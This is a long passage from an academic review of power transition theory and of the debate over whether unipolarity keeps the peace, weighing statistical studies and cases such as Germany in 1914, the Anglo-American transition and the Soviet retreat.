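The method depends on deciding which states belong to the same region. Fogg describes the approach Lemke developed in *Regions of War and Peace* (2002). A state's power declines with distance, at a rate that depends on how many miles a day an army could cover over the terrain at that date. Lemke took some of these speeds from unusual sources, such as missionary records. States belong to the same hierarchy if each can bring power to bear on the other. Lemke covered most of the world outside Europe and North America, and Fogg reports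 that Lemke had great success in explaining war within these hierarchies.

Any fixed boundary between hierarchies produces odd cases. Lemke put China and India in separate hierarchies because the Himalayas lie between them, but they fought a war there in 1962. Fogg avoids boundaries by giving every pair of states a degree of mutual relevance, which rises with their power and falls with the distance between them. France and Germany score high, while Oman and Venezuela score close to zero.

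This allowed Fogg to include nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001, more than 571,000 observations. In this sample, faster shifts in power were linked to war, which conflicts with Kim's result on growth rates. Fogg also found that the rising or dissatisfied state did not usually start the fighting.

The sample of 571,000 is less informative than its size suggests, because most of the observations are pairs of states that had nothing to fight about, and the wars are again few and clustered. Fogg measured power by the composite index, so some of the shifts he recorded may come from new states joining the system. The result is also mainly about small and middling states, and the leading state and a nuclear rival may not behave the same way.

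Gibler (2017) asked whether parity and conflict might have a common cause. States that formed at about the same time in the same region often start with similar resources and unsettled borders, and their relative power rarely changes much afterwards. For example, none of the states that emerged from Spanish rule in South America in the early nineteenth century was much stronger than the rest, and they fought over frontiers that the empire had never needed to draw precisely. In a large sample, such neighbours produce a link between parity and war even if parity has no effect. Gibler argued that the conditions under which states entered the system account for much of the link.

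His objection weakens regional tests more than tests of great powers. The major powers of the past two centuries formed at very different times, and Germany did not fight Britain in 1914 over a border both had inherited. The objection therefore does not affect the overtaking result in the table above, but regional evidence cannot make up for the small number of great-power wars as easily as Lemke hoped.

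The tests are also less independent of one another than they may appear. The University of Michigan Press lists Organski, Kugler, Houweling, Siccama, Kim, Lemke and Werner among the contributors to *Parity and War*. They did not always agree, and Kim published results that went against the theory, but most framed the problem as the theory does. The publisher claims their research shows that effective American guidance can secure peace for the next century. Four peaceful cases of preponderance, and a replication that finds little difference between small gaps and large ones, cannot support so strong a claim.

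### Before or after the overtaking

Power transition theorists disagree about whether war starts before or after the rising state overtakes the dominant one, and the timing is a clue to which side attacked. Statistical work could settle the disagreement if the dates were precise enough.

Houweling and Siccama had one power score for every five years and counted an overtaking and a war as connected if both fell in the same period of about 20 years. They call their design "rather primitive" and warn that a war may come early or late relative to the overtaking, and that there is no general theory of how long the wait should be. Their periods fit some of the wars loosely. For example, they connect the United States' war with Germany to the years 1920 to 1939, though the two countries did not go to war until December 1941.

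War can also cause an overtaking. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 falls in the middle of the period from 1856 to 1875. Through its victory, Prussia united the German states and took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France. A power score from 1875 therefore reflects the result of the war as well as the growth that came before it. A test based only on whether a war and an overtaking fell in the same period cannot distinguish wars that caused an overtaking from wars that resulted from one.

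Charles Doran proposed that the important moments are turning points in a single state's share of power, rather than one state overtaking another. At such a point a state's accelerating rise begins to slow, or its rise turns into decline, and its leaders find that the future they had planned for will not arrive. In the figures that Houweling and Siccama took from Doran's work, 11 of 20 cases with a turning point involved war, and none of the 16 cases without one did. By that count, turning points look like a necessary condition for war, which overtaking is not.

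The count is hard to trust because of how the turning points were dated. Houweling and Siccama (1991), in *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War*, point out that Doran later changed the dates of several of them, and that the changes strengthened the association with war. He may have had good reasons for each change, but a researcher who knows when the wars happened can hardly avoid being influenced by it. A turning point also shows up on a graph only once there are data for later years, so leaders at the time could not have seen it there, though they may have sensed that growth was slowing.

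Fogg's finding on who starts wars is some evidence that the declining state does, but it comes mostly from pairs of states far below great-power rank. For the great powers, the data show only that overtakings and wars tend to occur within the same couple of decades. The order of the two matters most for judging whether a leading state would strike first, but it has to be established from the history of particular cases.

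### Concentration of power in the whole system

Gilpin and Wohlforth made claims about the system as a whole, so a test of pairs of states can miss the effects they described. Houweling and Siccama cite the political scientist Jack Levy's count of 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 with at least one great power on each side. Very few of these became world wars. A wide lead in power might affect whether others join a war more than whether two powers start one.

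William Thompson and George Modelski measured leadership by sea power. Modelski counts a state as a world power only if it has at least half of the large warships in the system. In their data from 1494 onwards, only five states kept that position after a global war, and each state's lead then shrank until the next global war. Thompson concluded that a dispersal of power leads to global war. Spiezio (1990) found that from 1815 to 1939, war was less frequent when Britain's relative power was greater.

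Houweling and Siccama think Thompson and Modelski's scheme is partly true by definition. If a period counts as a global war because one state came out of it with most of the ships, the claim that global wars concentrate naval power could never be false. They also ask why the list leaves out the Thirty Years' War, when many historians trace the rules of the European state system to the treaties that ended it. Gilpin counted that war as one of his three hegemonic wars, so scholars who agree that large wars follow the decline of a leader still disagree about which wars those are.

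Edward Mansfield (1992) found that wars between major powers were most likely when power was moderately concentrated, and less likely when concentration was very low or very high. This contradicts Thompson and Spiezio only about systems where power is dispersed, in which they would expect the most war and he expects less. All three expect a highly concentrated system to be relatively peaceful, and to grow more dangerous as the leader's share of power begins to fall.

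The agreement is less useful for judging unipolarity than it seems, because concentration and unipolarity are different things. The usual index depends on the sum of the squares of the states' shares. With *N* states that have shares *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, it is

√[(Σ*s*² − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)],

which is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one state has everything. Suppose that there are five great powers. If one has 50 percent of the total and the others have 12.5 percent each, the index is 0.375. If two have about 38 percent each and the other three just under 8 percent each, the index is again 0.375. No state comes near the leader in the first system, while the second has exact parity at the top. Organski would have called one safe and the other dangerous, and a study that used only the index would treat them as identical.

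Houweling and Siccama combine the two kinds of evidence. In their account, wars begin between two states, often after an overtaking, and spread when power has become so dispersed that no state can stop them. They note that Britain and Russia warned Bismarck against moving on France in 1875, but that Britain waited in July 1914. Britain's share of power in 1914, and again in 1939, was lower than at any time since 1816. But a steadily falling share reaches a new low nearly every year, so these two lows are weaker evidence than they seem. The account does explain why a leading state that is still far ahead might keep a quarrel between two others small if it chooses to intervene.

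The Korean War fits badly with all of these results. Chinese and American armies fought each other there in 1950, soon after the Second World War had left the United States with a larger share of world output than it has had at any time since 1991. Wohlforth could reply that the system had two poles, because China was allied with the Soviet Union, and that the two sides were not fighting over who should lead it, because China had no prospect of matching American power. But a war between major powers did break out while one state was far ahead of every other in total output, and China was much weaker than the United States.

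## Past power transitions as case studies

Historians who study a single case can often find out which government wanted the war and whether its leaders were thinking about the power shift, because governments leave behind memoranda, budgets and meeting minutes. They can also date a decision to the week.

The method's weakness is that scholars choose the cases. In any period with several great powers, one of them is gaining on another, so a scholar who starts from a famous war and looks back for a rising state will nearly always find one. Power shifts that ended without war are easier to miss.

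### Germany's two rivals before 1914

Power transition scholars treat the First World War as a model case, in which Germany caught up with Britain and then fought it. Data on industrial output support this view. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from the political scientist Graham Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 percent in 1860 to 14.8 percent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 percent. German output therefore rose from 24 percent of Britain's to 109 percent, and the war began just after Germany overtook Britain, which is when Kugler and Tammen expect war.

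At sea, however, Germany was still well short of parity with Britain in 1914 and had stopped trying to reach it. Admiral Alfred Tirpitz began building a fleet to rival Britain's in the 1890s, and by 1902 the Earl of Selborne, the minister in charge of the British navy, was convinced that Germany was preparing it for a war with Britain. The British outbuilt the Germans and moved closer to France and Russia. From 1912 the German government put its extra money mainly into the army. In 1914 Britain had 29 large modern warships to Germany's 17, and about twice the tonnage.

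Britain's place as the leading state is also open to question, because the American economy had been larger since the 1870s. Britain still led in finance, trade and sea power, and the United States kept out of European quarrels. Treating Britain as the leading state is therefore reasonable, but it means ranking states by more than total resources.

German generals worried more about Russia, which by about 1910 had recovered from its defeat by Japan and from revolutionary unrest. In 1913 the Russian government announced an army programme that was forecast to give it three soldiers for every German soldier by 1917. French money was paying for railways that would cut Russia's mobilisation to two weeks. The German war plan allowed six weeks and depended on beating France before the Russians were ready.

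At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted war as soon as possible, while Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months to prepare the fleet. Historians disagree about how much the meeting mattered, since it did not lead to a decision for war. But Moltke and Tirpitz's disagreement makes sense if Moltke was comparing Germany with Russia, which was growing stronger relative to Germany, and Tirpitz was comparing it with Britain.

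In July 1914 Berlin promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia. According to the Belfer Center, it did so mainly because it feared that Germany's only ally would collapse and leave it helpless in a later war with Russia. On 29 July the German chancellor asked Britain to stay neutral. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, and Britain came in on 4 August, after German troops had entered Belgium. A government fighting to take Britain's place would probably not have begun by asking Britain to stay out, so the Anglo-German rivalry explains Britain's entry into the war much better than Germany's decision to start it.

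### Copeland: the declining state attacks

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland builds a general theory on this reading of 1914. He argues that the state that starts a major war is usually the strongest military power and attacks because it expects a deep and lasting decline. If there are several great powers, the declining state must be clearly stronger than each of the others before it will attack, because a long war with one would leave it exposed to the rest. It may attack a sole rival when the two are merely equal.

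Germany in 1914 had the best army in Europe, but Russia had about two and a half times its population and was only starting to industrialize. Copeland argues that German leaders feared what Russia would become, both then and in 1939, and he applies the theory to earlier wars as far back as Sparta and Athens. The Belfer Center cites his claim that Francis I of France deliberately attacked the Habsburgs in the 1520s to stop their rise. France in 1870 also fits, because its leaders thought they could beat Prussia and should do so before it grew further, though Bismarck had provoked them on purpose.

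Other wars in the same file fit Copeland's theory badly. The Ottomans in 1526, Sweden in 1630, and Japan in 1904 and 1941 were rising states that struck first. Copeland could answer that a state can be rising against one rival and declining against another, as Germany was. The documents support that answer for 1914, but it is too easy as a general defence, because almost any attacker with enough rivals will have been declining against one of them.

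In a book review in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), Jack Levy distinguishes two ways a power shift can lead to war, an attack by the rising state and a preventive war by the declining one. He thinks power transition scholars and their critics have both neglected the descriptive question of who starts these wars and when. Tammen and his colleagues had argued in *Power Transitions* that a leading state would avoid preventive war because it would be breaking its own rules and might lose its allies. Levy doubts this, since allies who like the existing order have more to fear from a new leader with different rules.

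### How the United States passed Britain

The American economy passed Britain's in the early 1870s, and by 1916 it was larger than that of the whole British Empire. Organski argued that the transition was peaceful because the United States accepted the order Britain led. The two countries nevertheless came close to war in the winter of 1895–96, more than twenty years after the American economy became the larger one, when the United States insisted on arbitration of a border dispute between Britain and Venezuela. Investors on the New York Stock Exchange panicked. In January 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that a war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility".

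The crisis came after parity if power is measured by total output, because the United States had already passed the 80-to-120 percent band. But its navy was still much smaller than Britain's, and American naval tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910, so a scholar who measured sea power would place the dangerous period later.

A scholar limited to the evidence of 1895 would have had trouble rating American satisfaction as high. The American secretary of state had just claimed that his country was practically sovereign in the Americas, and its high tariffs suggested little enthusiasm for Britain's system of free trade. Lemke and Werner's measure, which relies on military build-ups, might have classified the United States as dissatisfied because of its naval programme over the next decade. But Americans also traded heavily with Britain, borrowed in London and shipped their goods across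 seas that the Royal Navy kept open.

The sources suggest that much of the American satisfaction came after the crisis, as a result of British concessions. Britain gave way on Canadian boundaries, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. By the end of 1903, in the historian Anne Orde's judgement, it had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska and got nothing in return. The Belfer Center credits these concessions with helping to heal a long hostility. Organski's explanation may still be right about 1914, when the two countries were friendly, but for the period when war was most likely, it relies on a satisfaction that the peace helped to create.

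British motives are better documented. In 1901 Selborne saw that the Americans could afford a navy larger than Britain's whenever they chose to pay for one, and wrote that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out of its rule that the British fleet should match the next two largest combined. In 1904 its senior admiral thought Britain would certainly lose a war with the United States and that preparing for one was a waste of time. Britain had more pressing threats closer to home and could find no ally in the Americas.

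Salisbury thought Britain had missed its chance for a preventive war. He wrote that by intervening in the American Civil War Britain might have reduced the United States to "manageable proportions", and that such chances do not come twice. By 1900 the stakes were too small to justify a war. Britain was giving up influence an ocean away, and an American navy in the Caribbean did not threaten London as a German army on the Channel coast would have.

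The case therefore supports Gilpin's view that a leading state can give up commitments it no longer wants to pay for, and Powell's result that concessions remove a rising state's reason to fight. The outcome also depended on Germany. British leaders might have conceded less if Germany had not been building a fleet across the North Sea, and a count of two-country cases would miss this influence.

### The Soviet retreat

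During the Cold War the United States twice had an opportunity to act on a fear of being overtaken. From 1945 to 1949 it alone had nuclear weapons, and it produced about half of the world's output. NSC 68, the 1950 paper that shaped American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it, partly on the grounds that bombing alone probably would not make the Soviet Union give in and that Americans would find such a war repugnant. Later the Soviet economy seemed to be catching up. Official figures put its growth at 7 percent a year from 1950 to 1970, and Paul Samuelson's best-selling economics textbook projected that Soviet output would pass America's by the mid-1980s. The United States responded with arms, alliances and wars in other countries, but it did not attack the Soviet Union.

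Soviet growth then slowed, from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 2 percent by the early 1980s, according to American intelligence estimates. The military took a much larger share of output than in the United States. The army was still enormous, and the nuclear arsenal was roughly equal to the American one. The Soviet Union was therefore a declining state with rough military parity in a system of two great powers, which is close to the conditions under which Copeland expects the greatest danger.

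Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, chose to retreat. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. He withdrew from Afghanistan, let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989 without sending in the army, and in 1990 accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Gilpin had thought leaders of declining powers would find preventive war more attractive than retreat.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious reason why preventive war did not attract the declining Soviet Union. They made victory impossible, and they also made retreat safer, because a Soviet Union without Poland could still deter an invasion. Powell's model also gives no reason to attack when war would be that destructive. But nuclear weapons don't fully explain why the Soviet Union gave up eastern Europe peacefully. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 under the same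 nuclear threat, and Gorbachev could have held eastern Europe for some years longer, though his country would have been poorer for it. There is strong evidence that he let it go partly out of conviction, which a theory based only on power cannot account for.

He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, take the end of the Cold War as grounds for hope that the next shift in power may also be peaceful. Fortmann and Haglund (2014), in *Of ghosts and other spectres*, use it against scholars who think that wars between great powers must recur in cycles. The Cold War's peaceful end does count against the view that large changes in the ranking of states always bring war. It is weaker evidence about Organski's theory, because in the 1980s the Soviet Union, the weaker state, was falling further behind the United States.

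Joshua Shifrinson argues in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018) that a rising state will support a declining one that can still help it against another great power, and prey on one that cannot. How hard it presses depends on whether the declining state can still defend itself. His main cases are Britain after 1945, which the United States supported as a partner against Moscow, and the Soviet Union in the 1980s, which could not help Washington in this way. American policy toward the Soviet Union stayed fairly cautious until the revolutions of 1989 wrecked the Soviet position in eastern Europe. Washington then pushed to bring a reunified Germany into NATO on American terms.

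Shifrinson uses "prey" to mean taking advantage of weakness, which can stop well short of war, so his theory does not predict that such transitions will be violent. It does suggest that they leave grievances. It is hard to know how far the pattern extends, because there are only two main cases and the Soviet one ended in a collapse that few people foresaw. The Soviet case at least shows that a declining great power can suffer heavy losses at a rival's hands without fighting.

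### Powers whose growth slows

Michael Beckley (2023) argues in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* that the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years have been rising powers whose growth was slowing, rather than declining leaders or confident challengers. His definition, which the John Locke Foundation reprints, covers states whose booms "have slowed but not yet stopped". A long boom gives such a state the means to challenge others, and the slowdown gives it a motive, because its leaders want to revive growth by seizing markets and resources while they still can. This explains why a state that is doing well under the existing order would risk everything to overturn it, which has always been an awkward question for power transition theory.

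In *China Is a Declining Power* (2021), Brands and Beckley apply the idea to Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. Beckley's other examples include the United States of the 1890s, which went to war with Spain and took the Philippines a few years after the crash of 1893.

Japan is Beckley's strongest case, since it attacked a much larger economy that it had no prospect of overtaking. But the pressure in 1941 came mainly from an American oil embargo, which threatened to halt Japan's armed forces within a couple of years, and the Japanese economy had grown quickly in the 1930s. German output was also still growing well in 1913. German generals believed their military position relative to Russia had peaked, but Copeland's theory already covers that. Beckley and Brands treat slowing growth and peaking relative power as if they were the same thing, though a country can have either without the other.

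Other slowdowns did not lead to war. Japan's long boom ended around 1990, and the country stayed peaceful under American protection. A 2022 review in Responsible Statecraft of Brands and Beckley's later book welcomes their attention to a China that is levelling off, but treats the inference from 1914 and 1941 to the present as the most doubtful part of their argument. If Beckley is right, however, his argument is a problem for Wohlforth's claim that a wide power gap keeps the peace, because a challenger's leaders may be most tempted to act when they realise they will never close the gap.

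### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017) drew far more attention than any of these theories. He calls the danger of war between a rising and a ruling power the "Thucydides Trap" and counts 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war.

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes how his team searched standard histories for every instance since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. The team counted any conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year as a war. They argue that selection bias does not arise because they tried to include every case. That holds only if the rule for what counts as a case is clear, and the team concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power. A group of students and faculty at New York University who repeated the study found no formal definition of "rising"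 or "ruling" power. One of the books the team searched was Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics*, so a theorist of hegemonic war helped to supply the cases.

The list has also changed. MacDougall (2017), reviewing *Destined for War*, notes that Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases until 2014 and 12 in 16 from 2015, and that one peaceful case then replaced another before the book came out. The project's website listed 14 further candidates, seven of which led to war. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, calculates the effect of adding them. The last column of the table gives the probability of at least as many wars as were counted if war and peace were equally likely in each case.

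| Version of the list | Wars | Share | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2012–14 | 11 of 15 | 73% | 6% |
| Allison, from 2015 | 12 of 16 | 75% | 4% |
| With the 14 candidates added | 19 of 30 | 63% | 10% |
| Allison's list without two dynastic or religious rivalries | 10 of 14 | 71% | 9% |
| NYU's list without three such rivalries | 12 of 18 | 67% | 12% |
| Hanania's count since about 1950, candidates included | 1 of 7 | 14% | 99% |

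Only the published version is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. War is still the more common outcome in every version that covers the whole period, but the finding is much less secure than "12 of 16" sounds. The record since 1950 looks very different, and NYU also finds no direct wars among the recent cases on either list.

To show that power shifts are dangerous, one needs to compare the rate of war in Allison's cases with the rate between great powers when neither was gaining on the other, rather than with 50 percent. His list has no such pairs. Some of his cases also cover very long periods, in which at least one war is more likely. The Ottoman and Habsburg wars, for example, run from 1526 to 1699. If two great powers have a 2 percent chance of war in any year, they have about a 76 percent chance of fighting at least once in 70 years, whatever happens to their relative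 strength.

Hanania objects most strongly to the words "threatened to displace". A state that threatens another is already its antagonist, so the list includes only pairs of antagonists and then counts how many went to war. He compares this to watching the most aggressive men in a bar and drawing conclusions about everyone with strong arms. A rising country that sought no change in the order, like Japan after 1945, would not appear on the list. *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* raises the same doubt about the case that gave the trap its name, since Sparta may have feared Athenian conquests more than Athenian growth.

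Allison agrees with critics that 16 cases are too few for statistics, and says that his purpose was "to explore a phenomenon", not to supply a data set. He also stresses that leaders escaped the trap four times and could do so again. But he made a statistical claim in *The Atlantic* when he wrote that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China was more likely than not. MacDougall also finds the lessons of the peaceful cases hard to use, because Britain avoided war by giving way to the United States, while the United States avoided it by resisting the Soviet Union for forty years.

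Steve Chan's book lists many great-power wars that did not arise from a power transition. Reviewing it, Levy accepts that a transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but he adds, as a caution for Allison's critics, that one could still raise the risk a great deal. Allison's own team finds that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria.

### Which theory each case fits

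Each theory names a different state as the source of danger, so one can set its expectation beside what the three governments did.

| | Organski | Gilpin | Copeland | Beckley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Fits if Britain was the rival and industry the measure | Fits: two blocs, and fear of the future on both sides | Best fit, with Russia as the rival | Fits only if "peaking" refers to relative military power |
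| United States passes Britain | Fits if the United States was satisfied, which is hard to establish before 1900 | Best fit: the leading state cut its commitments | No war expected, because Britain lacked clear military superiority | The United States did turn expansionist, but against Spain |
| Soviet decline | No prediction, because the gap was widening | Fits, though by the route he thought less likely | Poor fit unless nuclear weapons ruled out an attack | Poor fit: growth slowed and the state retreated |

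Gilpin's theory fits the cases well partly because it rules out very few outcomes. Copeland's rules out more, so it is easier to prove wrong. It is right about 1914, since minutes and military plans show that German leaders expected to be weaker in three years. It has the most trouble with the Soviet Union, a declining superpower that gave up its empire without a major war.

In 1914 the expectation of decline mattered more than the existing balance of power, as Fearon's argument implies. Moltke believed that a few more years of Russian growth would leave Germany unable to defend itself. Expected decline did not lead to war in the other two cases, where the declining state could give up what it was losing and remain secure. British leaders did not think that American control of the Caribbean endangered their country, and Gorbachev still had a nuclear arsenal when he let eastern Europe go.

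## The years since 1991 as a test of the peaceful gap

The decades since the Soviet collapse are the only modern period in which to test whether a very wide gap in power keeps the peace. They are a poor test because they contain only one leading state, and because nuclear weapons, heavy international trade and American alliances in Europe and Asia, which might also keep the peace, were already in place.

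Wohlforth's 1999 argument nevertheless included predictions that events could contradict. He predicted that no state would fight the United States for leadership, that the other major powers would seldom fight one another, and that weaker states would side with the United States because they would lose too much by opposing it. In a passage that Monteiro quotes, he also wrote that no major power was likely to take "any step that might invite the focused enmity of the United States".

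The first prediction has held. The second held through the 1990s and 2000s, apart from a short war between India and Pakistan in 1999. The third fits most weak states, but the United States fought four wars against the exceptions between 1991 and 2011. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 contradicts the fourth, if the world was still unipolar then.

### Counting years at war

Monteiro's best-known evidence against the claim that a unipolar world is peaceful is a count of the years great powers have spent at war since 1816. He took the wars from the Correlates of War list and counted each great power separately in each year, so a year with two great powers counts twice. He changed the project's list of great powers, keeping only the United States and the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1989 and only the United States from 1990.

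| | 1816–1945 (several great powers) | 1946–1989 (two) | 1990–2011 (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The 59 percent depends heavily on how he treated occupations. The thirteen years appear to be 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo) and 2001 to 2011, when American troops were in Afghanistan or Iraq. For most of that last period they were fighting insurgents, because the Taliban government fell in 2001 and Saddam Hussein's in 2003. Soviet troops also fought insurgents in Afghanistan, from 1979 to 1989, but 14 war years are too few to include that war as well as Korea and Vietnam.

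Adding the Soviet years would raise the Cold War share from 16 to about 28 percent. Counting only the years in which the armies of two governments fought would instead cut the unipolar share to 4 years in 22, or 18 percent, the same as before 1945.

The number of new wars is better evidence for Monteiro, because it doesn't depend on how long an occupation lasts. At the rate of 1816 to 1945, a great power would be expected to enter about one war in 22 years. The United States entered four. If the earlier rate still held, the probability of that many would be between 1 and 2 percent. But the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and counting them as one episode raises the probability to about 7 percent.

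Neither measure accounts for how destructive a war was. The year 1991, when 148 Americans died in combat against Iraq, counts as much as 1944. Monteiro notes that some scholars think wars since the Cold War have killed fewer people, but he doubts that anyone can tell how much of the decline is due to unipolarity. He suggests that part of the decline may come from an American decision to spend heavily on equipment that keeps casualties low.

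### Weak states without a patron

Monteiro traces these wars to the weak state's lack of a great-power patron, a position he calls "extreme self-help". Most weak states respond by accommodating the leading state. Accommodation is less attractive to a state whose regional enemy is an American ally, because its safety would then depend on the goodwill of its enemy's protector.

He describes a second path to war besides the preventive attack on a state that arms. A weak state tries to make a small change without knowing how much the leading state will tolerate. His examples are Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 and Serbia's violence in Kosovo. After Iraq's defeat, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Serbia hoped for Russian help in 1999, but in May Russia agreed to a peace plan with the leading industrial countries and then pressed Serbia to accept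 NATO's offer.

Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* develops this into a general theory and reports that the United States was at war in 14 of the 24 years since the Cold War. Three political scientists reviewed the book in 2015 in Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*. Wohlforth wrote the introduction and declined to take sides, so his answer to Monteiro is still the one he gave in 2012.

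Beckley disputed the mechanism, pointing out that no country had started a nuclear weapons programme since 1991 and that the states Monteiro discussed had begun theirs during the Cold War. Local enemies give a weak state a reason to want the bomb, however many great powers there are. Beckley also thought the leading state has less reason to attack weak states when it has no rival, since a hostile government that might have helped Moscow during the Cold War was only a nuisance afterwards.

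Monteiro replied that the hostile states had little need to start programmes because they already had them. After 1991, he argued, a bomb became more valuable to a state without a protector, and attacking such a state became less risky because no rival great power would respond. In his reading, Iraq was attacked in 2003, Libya soon gave up its programme under an implicit threat, and Iran accepted limits on its programme. North Korea got the bomb, perhaps because it could already do terrible damage to South Korea. Later events fit the pattern. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and it has not attacked North Korea since that country's first nuclear test in 2006.

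He also conceded some points, claiming the preventive mechanism as an explanation for only one of the four wars in his table, Iraq in 2003. He called comparisons between unipolar and other systems "futile" because wars are too rare to test them. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier table, which makes that comparison, although he had also warned in the 2011 article that the unipolar era was too short to test his theory.

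Layne agreed that unipolarity is prone to war but traced the cause to the leading state. A state that nobody can restrain is tempted to use its forces because doing so seems to carry little risk. It also fights in places of little value to convince allies and rivals that it would fight in places that matter. Jeffrey Taliaferro, the third reviewer, asked why the United States turned to overthrowing governments in the Middle East after 2001, and why it chose Iraq when Iran was the stronger and rising state. Monteiro answered that the attacks of 2001 made American leaders less willing to tolerate uncertainty about Iraqi weapons. This is plausible, but the distribution of power was much the same in 2000 as in 2003. Unipolarity made the invasion possible at low risk, but it happened because of choices in Washington.

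### Why the strongest states have not fought one another

The absence of war between great powers since 1991 is less remarkable than the record since 1495 suggests. Levy counts 64 wars between great powers from 1495 to 1975, or one every seven or eight years. At that rate, 35 years without one would happen only about 1 percent of the time. But such wars became rarer after 1815. The main ones up to 1975 were the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 over Italy and Germany, the two World Wars and Korea. At that rate of seven in 160 years, 35 years without one would happen about a fifth of the time. The great powers of Europe avoided war with one another for almost four decades after 1815 and for 43 years after 1871.

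The peace among the great powers also began before the gap opened. No two of them fought a war in the 38 years between the Korean armistice of 1953 and the Soviet collapse, although Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. Whatever kept the peace in those years may also have kept it after 1991.

Scholars usually name nuclear weapons, trade and democracy as alternatives to the power gap in explaining the peace. Democracies have rarely if ever fought each other, which could explain peace between the United States and Japan or Germany but not between the United States and Russia or China. Trade may give states more to lose from war, but Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

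Nuclear weapons could explain the peace in most of the remaining cases. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India form 28 pairs, and in 15 of those both states are democracies. Of the other 13, nine consist of two nuclear powers, counting India since its tests in 1998. That leaves Russia and China each paired with Germany and Japan, and both Germany and Japan have an American promise of nuclear protection. So the peace in every pair has a possible explanation other than the power gap. Wohlforth's argument could still partly explain the last four, because the American promise is part of the engagement he described, but the United States made that promise during the Cold War.

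Monteiro attributes both the peace among the strongest states and the survival of the American lead to nuclear weapons. Without them, he argues, a major power could be safe only by matching the leading state's forces, so a lead in conventional arms would not last. A weaker state that has them can protect itself without catching up, and it has no need to challenge the leading state as long as that state accepts its economic growth and leaves its region as it is.

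In the roundtable, Layne saw a contradiction here. If fear of nuclear war stops a rising power from challenging a restrained leading state, it should also stop that power from challenging an aggressive one. Monteiro replied that a state will take greater risks when its survival is in danger. The reply is consistent, but it makes nuclear weapons a weaker guarantee of peace, which then also depends on the leading state's restraint and on how its rivals judge that restraint.

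Gilpin was less confident than either of them. Writing in 1988, he credited nuclear deterrence with preventing war between the superpowers and doubted that any war between them could stay limited. But he saw no state behaving "as if nuclear weapons had changed its overall set of national priorities". Governments still had other aims and prepared to fight for them. He also argued that knowing how terrible a hegemonic war would be did not rule one out, because leaders had seldom begun one knowingly. A small war could escape control, and a declining superpower might turn to nuclear blackmail. He concluded that only time would tell whether his theory held in the nuclear age. Less than four years later, the Soviet Union dissolved without resorting to the nuclear blackmail he feared.

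He and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think nuclear deterrence and military technology that favours defence make the present unlike the years before 1914, when many generals believed they could win quickly by attacking. They allow for crises and even large wars, possibly over Taiwan, but think a major war between the United States and China is unlikely. Their confidence depends on both sides keeping weapons that can survive an attack, and they accept that the risk could change if one power had a foolproof offensive weapon. Monteiro himself, in his 2011 article, counted a chance of destroying Russia's nuclear forces in a first strike among America's advantages. If that was true, mutual deterrence was weaker in those years than the nuclear explanation requires, and American restraint deserves more of the credit for the peace.

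Future evidence could separate these explanations better than the record so far. If the American lead disappears and the peace lasts, the lead was not necessary. If the United States withdrew its protection from Germany or Japan, their relations with Russia and China would show how much the peace depended on that protection. A sharp fall in trade between the United States and China would test the argument that trade keeps the peace. Records of what leaders feared during crises would also help, because they could show whether a government held back because it expected to lose a conventional war or because it feared nuclear escalation.

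### Whether the world is still unipolar

Some of this evidence may already exist, depending on whether and when unipolarity ended. In 2015 Layne thought it was over. China's price-adjusted output had passed America's the year before, and China was building forces that might soon push the United States out of East Asia or make staying too risky.

Monteiro argued that a great power must be able to carry on sustained military operations in at least one region beyond its own, at a level similar to that of the strongest state. China could not do this, and American leaders did not have to worry about a Chinese military response when they invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. By his definition, the world would still be unipolar even if all American forces left East Asia.

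Layne objected that Monteiro's rule would have excluded Prussia and Habsburg Austria, which everyone at the time regarded as great powers. Monteiro judges definitions by their usefulness, and his helps explain why the United States could invade distant countries so freely. It is much less useful for judging the risk of war between the two strongest states. A war over Taiwan would take place off China's coast, where it would matter little if China could not fight in the Middle East. By his definition, the world could remain unipolar while its two strongest states were close to war in the one region where they were evenly matched.

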